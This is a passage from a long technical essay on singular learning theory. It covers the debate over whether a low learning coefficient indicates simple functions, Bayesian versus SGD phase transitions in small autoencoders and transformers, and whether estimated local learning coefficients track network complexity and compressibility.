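| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |

The corrected model does favour x⁴ over 1, but because of x⁴'s higher multiplicity, not λ. A higher multiplicity adds powers of a logarithm to the low-loss volume. Suppose the prior is uniform between −2 and 2 for each parameter. The settings that match x⁴ to within 0.01 in every coefficient then fill about 50 times the volume of the settings that match the constant 1 equally closely. With a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to about 100 times as much data, the ratio is about 120. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, whereas a difference of 1/2 in λ would have increased the ratio by a factor of about ten. In the first version of the model, the same ratios favour the constant.

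Skalse's single data point further weakens the example. At x = 1 the output is the sum of the five coefficients, and raising θ₁ always raises that sum at the same rate. If the loss is computed only on this point, λ is 1/2 and m is 1 at every setting that fits, so neither number gives a reason to prefer any of the five functions.

A smaller model, also original, does what Skalse wanted. It has two parameters, u and v:

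f(x) = u·x² + (1 + v³)·x⁴

The model has a lower learning coefficient λ when it computes x⁴ than when it computes x², the function of lower degree. It computes x⁴ when u = 0 and v = 0. Near that setting, the errors in the two coefficients are u and v³, so the loss behaves like u² + v⁶ and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The model computes x² when u = 1 and v = −1. Near that setting, both errors grow in proportion to the change in the parameters, so the loss behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1.

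To keep the coefficient of x⁴ within 0.001 of its correct value, v can range over an interval 0.2 wide around 0, but only about 0.0007 wide around −1. A flat prior therefore puts about 300 times as much weight near x⁴ as near x². By the λ/n theorem, a Bayesian learner needs 50% more examples to learn x² than to learn x⁴ equally well. Exactly one parameter setting produces each function, so x⁴ is not preferred because more settings produce it.

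Swapping x² and x⁴ in the formula reverses the preference. Both models satisfy the theory's assumptions, so no theorem that covers all singular models can imply that a low λ means a simple function. This confirms Skalse's general claim, although his own example doesn't. It doesn't show that λ and simplicity are unrelated in neural networks, where Skalse thinks low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity. He describes his example as artificial and cherry-picked.

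### What λ measures instead

Murfet told Skalse that he wasn't sure, without more thought, which polynomial had the lower coefficient, but he granted the general claim that some model must give an intuitively simple function the higher coefficient. He replied that λ measures a different kind of complexity.

The usual formal measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it on a universal computer. This is a property of the function and does not depend on any statistical model, whereas the learning coefficient λ is a property of a parameter setting within a particular model. Murfet describes λ as the extra information needed to refine a setting that is already almost right. Suppose we know a setting whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum and want one within 1/(n+1). Specifying the smaller region takes about λ/n more nats.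 With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, that is 0.005 nats, the same as the excess loss per example in the λ/n theorem. The two agree because a Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in its free energy.

A function can therefore have a very short program and still have a high λ in some model, as x² does in the two-parameter example. Skalse concluded that it is a type error to say that a function has a low λ, since the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another.

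Hoogland replied that Kolmogorov complexity has a similar weakness because it depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing computers shifts it by at most a constant, so people compare functions on one computer and ignore the constant. He proposed treating λ the same way, by looking at differences within one architecture. He considered Skalse's polynomial pathological because its symmetries are generic: its factors can be rescaled at every setting. He thought the interesting degeneracies appear only at particular solutions.

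Hoogland's example is a ReLU network with one input, whose graph is made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces have different slopes, moving the kink between them changes the function. If the pieces line up, the kink disappears, and the network can move its hidden position without changing the function until it reaches the next kink. A function with fewer visible kinks leaves more of this freedom. Hoogland expects other simple structures in a network to have similar effects on the loss landscape.

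The example gives a good reason to expect λ and simplicity to go together in ReLU networks. But comparing coefficients within one model does not answer the objection in general. The comparison in the two-parameter model is already within one architecture, and the degeneracy is as local as Hoogland asks for, since it exists only at v = 0. Yet the function of higher degree still has the lower λ. Hoogland also conjectured that the coefficients of two model classes might agree up to some bound, as Kolmogorov complexities do. Skalse answered that this would be trivially true, since λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class. They eventually agreed that the link between λ and simplicity depends on the parameter-function map. Hoogland hoped that most details of the map would not matter, but Skalse doubted it because different architectures generalize in noticeably different ways.

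### Murfet's two questions

To find where they really disagreed, Murfet divided the generalization puzzle in two in his replies to Skalse:

- (i) How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalize at all, when classical formulas such as the Bayesian information criterion penalize every parameter?
- (ii) Why do neural networks in particular, among all such models, generalize well in practice?

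Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering (i), since λ replaces that penalty with a smaller one. He acknowledges the gaps described earlier: the formulas assume unlimited data, SGD is not Bayesian learning, and the technical conditions may not hold. But he doesn't feel much need to close these gaps himself, because the theory has already removed the mystery for him.

Skalse accepts the answer to (i) but doesn't find the question very mysterious. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so having many hypotheses is not a problem in itself. He also argues that results for unlimited data add little, because classical learning theory already shows that any model with a finite VC dimension generalizes once it has enough data.

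The classical guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem Skalse cites requires on the order of d/ε² examples for a model with VC dimension d to come within ε of its best achievable error rate. If d is 500,000 and ε is 5 percentage points, that is about 200 million examples, whereas his network had 50,000. When a commenter objected that such bounds are very loose for networks, Skalse replied that he meant them only for cases where there is enough data to outweigh the inductive bias. Watanabe's theorem is a real advance on (i) because it gives the size of the error, not just an upper bound, but it also requires a large n.

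On (ii), Murfet conceded the point. He said that any answer has to include something specific to neural networks, and that the theory had few such results. He mentioned learning coefficients for some networks with tanh activations, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and a forthcoming result by Aoyagi that λ stays bounded in deep linear networks however many layers they have. He considered these far from an answer, and said nobody had explained what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

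Murfet did claim that the theory makes (ii) more precise. Watanabe's formula gives the error of a setting drawn from the posterior as roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the lowest loss in that region and ν is the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this step isn't trivial, but thought studying the parameter-function map would get closer to a solution.

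They also discussed how others had presented the theory. Skalse thought that Hoogland's post, and one by Liam Carroll called *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, gave the impression of answering (ii). Carroll replied that his title was ambiguous enough about what it claimed, and that almost nobody knew anything about the theory when he wrote the post. Murfet defended both posts on technical grounds but called the criticism of the messaging fair, and said he had met people who believed the theory had settled (ii). The impression has lasted, as one published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Another page's summary of the same talk describes the theory as an attempt to understand and predict generalization.

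Murfet said he now saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure rather than in explaining generalization, though he thought that work might eventually lead back to generalization. Skalse agreed, and had already written in his post that the theory might explain double descent well, or grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data.

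The exchange changes how much we lose by adopting the geometric reading. On (ii), we can no longer use Murfet's formula as a statement about trained networks. We lose a useful way of putting the question, but not an answer, because the Bayesian reading did not provide one. On (i), the loss is more noticeable, because we can no longer use λ/n to explain why a particular network trained by SGD has a small error. But the theorem is still true of Bayesian learners, and one kind of learner is enough to show that a large parameter count does not rule out good generalization.

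Half a year later, Murfet took a position consistent with this, telling Filan that the LLC makes sense as a measurement even without a link between the posterior and SGD. If experiments showed the coefficient tracking structure inside networks, he expected the missing proof of that link to start to seem "a little bit academic". This argument supports λ as a measurement but does not change the case for (ii).

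### The parameter-function map as an alternative

Skalse believes he has the actual explanation for why networks generalize, and it has two parts. The first is that a neural network's parameter-function map is exponentially biased towards simple functions. The probability that randomly chosen parameters give a function with Kolmogorov complexity K is very roughly 2^(−K), so a function that needs 20 bits to describe would turn up about a billion times as often as one that needs 50. The second is that training by SGD is roughly like drawing at random from the parameter settings near the origin that fit the training data. Together these imply, much as in Erdil's counting argument, that training usually finds a simple function.

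Skalse accepts that one could repair the explanation based on λ by assuming that the map favours simple functions and that low λ goes with simplicity. He thinks both assumptions are probably true, but he says the first makes λ unnecessary to the explanation.

A commenter answered that Skalse's account doesn't explain (ii) either. You can describe a function by describing the map from parameters to functions and then specifying the region of parameter space that computes it. Each bit of the second description can halve the space, so a region that fills 1/1,024 of it takes about 10 bits to specify. The function's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than the combined length of the two descriptions. So if the map has a short description, a complicated function can't fill much of the space. This holds for polynomials as well as neural networks.

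The argument gives only an upper limit on a function's volume, so complicated functions can't take up much, but simple ones may take up almost none. The commenter calls such simple functions blind spots, and thinks the real question is why neural networks have fewer harmful ones than polynomials do. Lecture slides by Ard Louis (2025), a physicist who studies the bias of these maps, also compare polynomial fits with networks with layers of 1,000 units. Louis says the central theoretical conundrum is why networks end up with the solutions that work.

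Neural networks struggle to learn some simple functions. Suppose that each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. Specifying the subset takes at most 100 bits, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations once it has somewhat more than 100 examples. Kaarel, a participant in a discussion of *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, gives this kind of problem as an example of the difficulty. It counts against at least one part of Skalse's account, because either the map gives these simple functions too little volume or SGD doesn't sample from the settings that fit.

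Another commenter tried to explain the bias using λ. Suppose a network three neurons wide generates the data and a network four neurons wide learns from them, so the learner has a spare neuron. If the spare neuron has the same input weights as another, the two can split the output in any proportion, and if its output weight is zero, its input weights are free. The settings that fit perfectly are therefore more degenerate than they would be if the data came from a network four neurons wide, and λ is lower. This makes a link between low λ and small networks plausible, and the commenter thought it closer to a proof than Skalse's own account of the bias. Skalse replied that one could probably prove the link in either framework, given suitable assumptions, but asked whether the argument just assumes that the bias of neural networks matches the world. The commenter said it assumes only that small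 networks are a good match for whatever generates real data. That is a weaker assumption, but explaining why it should be true is a large part of (ii).

The two approaches are more similar than the dispute suggests. Both explain a learner's preferences by how much of parameter space different solutions occupy, and both assume that training samples that space roughly in proportion to volume. Skalse's approach compares total volumes, while λ describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. These can differ, as in the 15-parameter polynomial, where x⁴ had about 50 times the volume of the constant although both had the same λ. If SGD does not sample roughly in proportion to volume, both explanations are in doubt. One commenter thought the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than Skalse allows, because networks that learn modular addition sometimes memorize their training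 examples when a general solution is available.

### A later attempt to connect networks with programs

*From SLT to AIT* (2025), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, approaches (ii) through algorithmic information theory, which studies Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian learning whose hypotheses are all possible programs. Short programs get most of the prior weight without any special rule because there are many ways to pad them with useless bits. Solomonoff induction has an error bound that holds for any amount of data and any choice of inputs. The post derives a similar bound for Bayesian learning over a network's parameters.

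Take any setting of the parameters as a reference. Over n examples, the learner's total expected loss in bits is at most

(total expected loss of the reference) + n·ε + C(ε)

Here ε is a freely chosen tolerance, and C(ε) is the number of bits needed to pick out, from the whole prior, the settings whose predictions match the reference to within ε on every input. If C is 5,000 bits at ε = 0.01, then over 100,000 examples the learner's average loss is at most 0.06 bits per example higher than the reference's. Over 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.51 bits per example.

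The bound avoids two of the limits that Murfet and Skalse discussed. It holds for finite data, and the examples need not be independent draws from one distribution, so it also covers a learner that trains on outdoor photographs and then has to classify indoor ones. But it requires the matching settings to agree with the reference on every input the learner might receive, not just on average over the training distribution. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether C(ε) grows like a coefficient times log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If it does, a quantity related to λ would reappear.

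The bound is useful only if some setting predicts well and has a small C. Whether a network has such settings for real problems is (ii) again, in a form that allows comparison with programs. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that a Bayesian learner over programs can do nearly as well as one over any network, because a computer can simulate the network. The converse would mean that a network's prior is nearly as good as a prior over programs. The post considers this likely false for arbitrary architectures, because its definition of a network includes families of polynomials.

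A natural candidate is the class of architectures that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can do this, and so can recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input. The post's author at first thought this ability would be enough, but found the proof harder than expected and now suspects the architecture may need some further property. A proof would give a reason for preferring some neural networks to polynomials, which neither Watanabe's theorems nor Skalse's account provides. It would still be a result about Bayesian learning, so applying it to networks trained by SGD would require the same missing link between Bayesian learning and SGD.

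## Whether the predicted phase transitions occur in gradient training

After the exchange with Skalse, Murfet's case for singular learning theory rested mainly on its account of phase transitions. The theory predicts the amount of data at which a Bayesian learner should move from one kind of solution to another. Only experiments can show whether SGD behaves similarly.

### The critical sample size

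Suppose again that region A is simpler and region B more accurate, with a loss lower by ΔL and a learning coefficient higher by Δλ. If we ignore the smaller terms in the free energy formula, B's better fit exactly offsets its extra complexity when

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n

The posterior favours A below this critical sample size and B above it. With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the crossing comes at about 4,170 examples. With Δλ = 10 it comes at about 9,120, slightly more than twice as many, because log n has also grown. The switch is fairly sharp. If A and B hold all the posterior weight between them, B's share with Δλ = 5 rises from 5% at about 3,830 examples to 95% at about 4,510.

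If B has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the posterior favours B from the start. So when the posterior moves to a region of lower loss, λ normally rises.

Until recently, it was uncertain whether the predicted transitions occur even for a Bayesian learner. Murfet told Filan that the unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent the transitions. He and his colleagues had been sceptical about a year earlier, even for toy models.

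### Samples in a posterior and steps in training

In the Bayesian theory, n is the number of examples the posterior is conditioned on. Engineers count training in steps and often reuse the same data many times. A network that makes 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples has n = 1,000 throughout. That dataset has only one posterior, so the posterior can't undergo a transition while the network trains.

To apply the prediction anyway, we have to assume that SGD's preference at step t evolves like the posterior for some number of examples n that increases with t. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. Nobody has a formula relating n to t, and Murfet told Filan that the relation between n and training is unclear, so we can't convert 4,170 examples into a step number. We can only predict that simple solutions will come before complex ones.

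The posterior's preference between A and B also doesn't depend on how far apart they are, whereas SGD has to travel through the settings in between. If every path crosses a ridge of higher loss, SGD may stay in A long after the posterior has shifted to B. In standard models of noisy descent, the waiting time grows exponentially with the ratio of the ridge's height to the strength of the noise. A ratio of 10 multiplies the wait by about 22,000, and a ratio of 20 by about 485 million.

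### A direct test in a small autoencoder

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in one model. The model is a small network that compresses six numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six, so it has to store more features than it has dimensions. Each input has one nonzero entry, in a random position and with a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix and b contains six biases, for a total of 18 parameters.

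The six columns of W can be drawn as arrows in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular arrangements of these arrows are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero. In a k-gon, k arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the standard version, the remaining arrows have length zero and negative biases, so the network outputs zero for those features. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose remaining arrow has a bias of 1/12 instead of a negative bias, so the network outputs a small constant for the feature it doesn't represent.

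| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

We can check two of these coefficients by counting parameters. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so 17 of the 18 parameters matter at the hexagon, and λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, the spare arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the output. This frees three more parameters, so λ = 14/2.

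For the move from pentagon to hexagon, ΔL is 0.02055 and Δλ is 1.5, so the equation above gives a crossing at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, a bell curve centred on zero that penalizes large weights. The hexagon has larger weights than the pentagon, which adds 2.75 to its free energy and moves the predicted crossing to 601. They sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, with ten datasets at each size, and sorted the samples by shape. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

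A version with five inputs also behaved as the formula predicted. The posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. A variant of the square with one positive bias had lower loss than the plain square but never dominated the posterior.

These results are good evidence that the formula describes this model's posterior at a few hundred examples, but the agreement on 601 is less precise than it looks. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood, and they include only the prior's contribution to them. Doubling the width of the prior would move the prediction to about 485. The probability model printed in the paper also uses half the squared error, which would put the crossing near 1,320, but the calculation uses the whole squared error. The samples agree with the calculation, so the half is probably a slip in the text.

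### What SGD did in the same model

Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20, starting close to a square. The loss stayed on plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the plateaus matched the losses of the known critical points. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, showed the same pattern. SGD therefore slows down at the same polygons that dominate the posterior.

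"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" lists eight transitions under SGD. Six are between variants of the square, one is from a square to the pentagon, and one is from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. In all eight, the loss fell and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose. For the most degenerate squares, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, but they still ranked the points correctly.

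The transitions match the predictions less well than the plateaus do. The pentagon-to-hexagon transition, which has the best evidence in the posterior, never appeared under SGD. Chen and colleagues suggest that a ridge may separate the two regions, or that the transition is just very unlikely at each step. The square-to-pentagon transition did appear under SGD, but its predicted critical sample size is about 380, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into their posterior samples for sample sizes below 400. No transition in the six-input model has solid evidence from both the posterior and SGD.

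The last of the eight transitions shows most clearly that SGD was not following the posterior for its own dataset. At 1,000 examples, the hexagon ranks first in the sampled posterior, the plain pentagon second and the 5⁺-gon third. By the free energy formula, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,600 examples, but SGD moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon while training on 1,000. It did not move to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the same λ as the 5⁺-gon and a lower loss. Reaching the 5⁺-gon requires changing only the spare arrow and its bias, while reaching the hexagon requires moving all the arrows. Descent to a nearby point of lower loss is therefore enough to explain why SGD went to the 5⁺-gon.

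Ridges can also impede methods designed to sample the posterior. With 4,000 examples, most of Chen and colleagues' sampling chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of them reached the hexagon.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever SGD moves from one plateau to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They don't claim the converse, that every posterior transition should appear in training. They find a Bayesian antecedent for six of the eight SGD transitions. The other two, both between variants of the square, would occur at sample sizes so small that minor changes in the constants decide the result.

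The hypothesis mostly amounts to the claim that λ rises when the loss drops. A drop between plateaus already lowers the loss, and as Murfet explained in a forum comment, the only real obstruction to an antecedent at large n is a λ that fails to rise. The antecedent may occur at a sample size larger than the training set, so the move to the 5⁺-gon counts as a success even though its critical sample size is 1,600. Transitions in which both the loss and λ fall would refute the hypothesis, and Hoogland and colleagues later recorded stages of transformer training in which the LLC estimate falls.

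The order of the transitions provides a stricter test. If SGD visits regions in the same order as the posterior, each transition should reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. The observed sequences fit this. The move from the square to the pentagon lowers the loss by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and the move to the 5⁺-gon lowers it by about 0.005.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* comes closest to predicting transitions under SGD. Before running its tests, it derives from the Bayesian theory that an agent's regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best possible, should drop suddenly between plateaus as the LLC rises. In the experiments, regret did fall as the LLC rose. The theory therefore correctly predicted the direction of both changes in a new setting, but the prediction did not include when they would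 happen.

### Explaining a transition that was already known

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applies the same trade-off to a transition that Panwar and colleagues reported in 2024. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, sees a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y) and has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each y is a weighted sum of the eight entries of x, plus noise. All pairs in a sequence share the same weights, which come from a fixed list of M possibilities, called tasks.

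The transformer can memorize the M tasks and identify which one the pairs come from. It can also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the pairs alone and works equally well on other tasks. Memorization gives a lower loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but at intermediate values of M, transformers first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorization.

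The proposed explanation is that increasing M shrinks the loss gap between the two solutions and raises the memorizing solution's learning coefficient λ. When M is small, memorization has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training goes straight to it. At intermediate M, training first approaches ridge regression and then switches to memorization. When M is large, training ends before the switch.

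This explanation came after the transition was already known, but part of it could have been wrong. It required the λ of the memorizing solution to rise with M and overtake that of ridge regression around the point where the temporary ridge stage appears. The paper estimates the LLC of fully trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters and finds this crossing. Unexpectedly, the memorizing solution's estimate stops rising above M = 32. The paper suggests that the transformers may only partly achieve this solution.

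The Bayesian prediction was not met at large M. A Bayesian learner should always abandon ridge regression for memorization eventually, because memorization has the lower loss, but the transformers trained on 362 or more tasks never did. The paper considers several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but doesn't decide between them.

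With Δλ = 10, shrinking the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the critical sample size n from about 9,120 to about 117,000. As long as nobody knows how n relates to training steps, one can always attribute a missing transition to too little training.

### A diffusion model of SGD

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to derive the missing connection between SGD and the posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the regions of low loss. A random walker's distance from its starting point grows with time t as t^(1/2) in open space, but only as t^α, with α below 1/2, in a porous material. In their model α = d/(2λ), where d, the spectral dimension, describes how fast the walk fills the space it can reach.

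One derivation shows that, within a region where λ is roughly constant, SGD should settle into a posterior with a different temperature, which depends on λ and on the length scale ξ at which one examines the landscape. It assumes large batches and a steady state, and doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

A more basic limit is that the model neither predicts phase transitions nor explains them afterwards. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that λ tends to be constant away from transitions, so the result describes how SGD behaves within a region, not when it moves to another.

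The evidence for the steady state comes from many copies of a small network trained on the same simple dataset. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. After the temperature correction, the two distributions almost coincided. However, ξ was chosen by checking which values brought the theory close to the observed distribution, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

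Another of their tests gives little information about λ. The theory requires d ≤ λ, and this held for every model in their table. But they measure α and compute d as 2λα, so the requirement holds exactly when α ≤ 1/2, whatever the value of λ. The test confirms that the weights move slowly late in training, which one can see without a learning coefficient.

### Grokking and other recent cases

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats the memorizing and generalizing solutions in grokking as competing regions. It derives exact formulas for the LLC in shallow networks with quadratic activations, and finds that LLC curves correlate with how severe the grokking is and track the onset of generalization. The analysis accounts for transitions as they happen but does not forecast them.

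The leading terms of the free energy can't explain the delay in grokking. Both solutions fit the training data about equally well, so ΔL is close to zero and the region with the lower λ should have the lower free energy at any sample size where the formula holds. That would explain why the network ends up generalizing, but not why it first spends thousands of steps memorizing. The dataset doesn't grow during those steps, so the delay must come from the way SGD moves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* likewise acknowledges that its trade-off doesn't cover transitions to lower complexity unless the smaller terms are included. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) asks how far the free energy can be extended to predict when a model will grok.

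*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how copy heads, the parts of a transformer that copy earlier items in a sequence, emerge. It makes predictions from the theory before comparing them with trained networks. But it trains those networks by Langevin dynamics, with the noise set so that they sample the posterior. Agreement would therefore support the theory of the posterior, but it would not show whether ordinary SGD behaves the same way.

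### Stages that need no posterior

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is another explanation for training that passes from simple solutions to complex ones. In this account, gradient descent slows down near one critical point after another, each with a lower loss than the last. The best-studied cases are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn and tend to learn the largest components of the target first.

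Suppose a model has to learn the numbers 3, 1 and 0.3, each as a product of two weights, by minimizing half the sum of the squared errors. All six weights start at 0.01. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the products reach half their targets at times of about 1.7, 4.6 and 13.3. Each product grows slowly at first because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both start small. The loss therefore falls in stages, and after each stage the model uses one more component.

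The stages of gradient training do not depend on the number of examples. They would be the same with unlimited data, even though the posterior would then be concentrated on the final solution throughout. Falling loss and rising complexity are therefore weak evidence that SGD resembles the posterior, since gradient descent can produce both without resembling it.

Murfet told Filan that the posterior's progress towards higher λ is exactly what happens in deep linear networks, and that anyone who expects networks in general to behave like them has already accepted much of the story from singular learning theory. That is fair for the order of solutions. λ is also defined for any network, whereas the rank of a matrix is a natural measure of complexity only in special cases. But in the example above, the gradient and the initial weights, not λ, determine the timing.

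Large language models are a further difficulty because their loss usually falls smoothly. Murfet told Filan he guesses that transitions in these models are confined to some of the weights or some of the data. A model might be stuck at a critical point for one skill while it steadily memorizes the names of US presidents, so the total loss never reaches a plateau. He added that nobody knows whether the predicted transitions matter for very large models. Conversely, a sudden drop in the loss doesn't show that anything inside the network changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated patterns, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

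### The argument from nonlinear dynamics

Defenders of the geometric reading also have a non-Bayesian reason to connect degeneracy with transitions. Chen and colleagues appeal to the general principle in nonlinear dynamics that the singularities of a potential shape the paths of a system moving downhill on it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* cites the same principle to support its unknown rule for how SGD selects solutions.

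The standard example is the potential V(x) = x⁴ + ax², where x moves downhill and a is a parameter. If a is positive, the only stable state is x = 0. If a is negative, x = 0 is the top of a hump between two stable states at ±√(−a/2). As a slowly decreases, two stable states replace the single one when a passes through zero, where V = x⁴ and the minimum is degenerate.

The learning coefficient changes at this point. It is 1/2 at every minimum when a is nonzero, and 1/4 when a = 0. Motion also becomes very slow there. Starting from x = 1, the system takes about 2 units of time to come within 0.01 of the minimum when a = 1, but about 1,250 when a = 0. This slowdown is a reason to expect training to linger near degenerate points, and it doesn't depend on a posterior.

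This example is harder to apply to a network. Its stable states appear and vanish as the parameter a changes, but when a network trains on a fixed dataset with a fixed loss function, the loss landscape stays fixed and nothing corresponds to a. The network moves between critical points that were there from the start. The example is closer to a comparison between training runs. In the regression experiments, changing the number of tasks, M, changes the landscape, and the final solution changes from memorization to ridge regression somewhere between 128 and 362 tasks.

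λ also leaves out much of what happens even in one variable. Its value is the same on both sides of a = 0, so it doesn't reveal whether there are one or two stable states. When there are two, the starting sign of x decides which one the system reaches. In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can write down the potential and look for such points in advance. The principle helps to explain why the same polygons appear in the posterior and on the plateaus of SGD, but Chen and colleagues say that there is no necessary relation between the transitions of the two processes.

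## Whether the estimated coefficient tracks complexity

The posterior's transitions need not match those of training, so the case for the geometric reading depends heavily on measurement. The reading's most modest claim is that an LLC estimate measures how complex a trained network is, regardless of how the network was produced. Researchers have compared estimates with the true λ in the few networks where it can be calculated. In other networks, they have compared estimates with other signs of complexity, such as how well the network compresses.

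### Networks whose coefficient is known

A single matrix can compute anything a deep linear network can, but the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient of these networks. Lau and colleagues ran their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the true values. They measured first at a known global minimum and then at the point where SGD had stopped, as one has to do in practice. The second measurement used the same data to find the minimum and to measure around it, but they saw no loss of accuracy.

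This success is surprising because the sampler has no guarantee of working on such landscapes. Suppose we minimize w⁴ by repeatedly subtracting 0.01 times the gradient, 4w³. From w = 5, the first step lands on the minimum at zero, but from w = 8, the steps overshoot to about −12.5 and then to 65. A sampler that adds random noise can move into the region where the steps overshoot. *From Global to Local* shows that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the standard convergence theorems to apply. The paper describes the accuracy of local estimates as an open theoretical problem.

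The same paper compares five samplers on deep linear networks, where it generates solutions with different degrees of degeneracy within one model. The most accurate sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts each parameter's step size according to the size of its recent gradients.

These tests show that the estimator can recover λ in very large models. But in each test the network can represent the target matrix exactly, so the degeneracy around the solution is also exact. In networks trained on photographs or text, it may not be.

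### Training settings and test accuracy

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) one at a time. The LLC estimate was lower and test accuracy was higher with higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum. The estimate was also lower with stronger L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. The LLC estimate could distinguish between the networks, but the training loss could not, because it fell to zero in most runs.

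This is a correlation across training settings, not yet a prediction of test error. A higher learning rate could lower the LLC and raise accuracy through separate mechanisms. Knowing the LLC would then help us little in predicting accuracy once we knew the learning rate. A prediction would require fitting a rule to some networks and using it to forecast the accuracy of others. It would also help to train many networks with identical settings but different random seeds, and check whether those with lower LLC estimates classify new images better.

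The true λ of ResNet18 is also unknown, so nobody can calibrate the estimates against it. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, such as the same architecture and data with one setting changed.

### Compressing language models

A network that uses little of its capacity should tolerate compression, such as coarse rounding of its weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLC estimates agree with compressibility as an independent sign of complexity.

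The argument starts from a theorem about a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. To transmit n data points, the sender first describes a parameter setting, then sends the data in a code that is efficient for that setting. If the architecture can represent the true distribution exactly, some such code exceeds the ideal length by only λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, plus a bounded remainder. With λ = 50, m = 1 and 10,000 data points, the leading term is about 660 bits, compared with about 6,600 for a regular model with 1,000 parameters. The expression matches the complexity terms in Watanabe's free energy formula, but here it measures excess message length.

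Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They took models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. After they excluded some checkpoints from the fit, a straight line fitted the relationship for each model with an R² of at least 0.98.

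Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. With low-rank approximations of the weight matrices, the size needed mostly grew with the LLC, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Models with higher LLC estimates also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, but noise of the same absolute size in every weight gave no simple pattern. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

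The R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC and the number of levels both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the number of levels against the training step, and those curves closely resemble the ones against the LLC. Many quantities that increase steadily during training might fit about as well. A stricter test would compare models that differ in complexity at the same training step.

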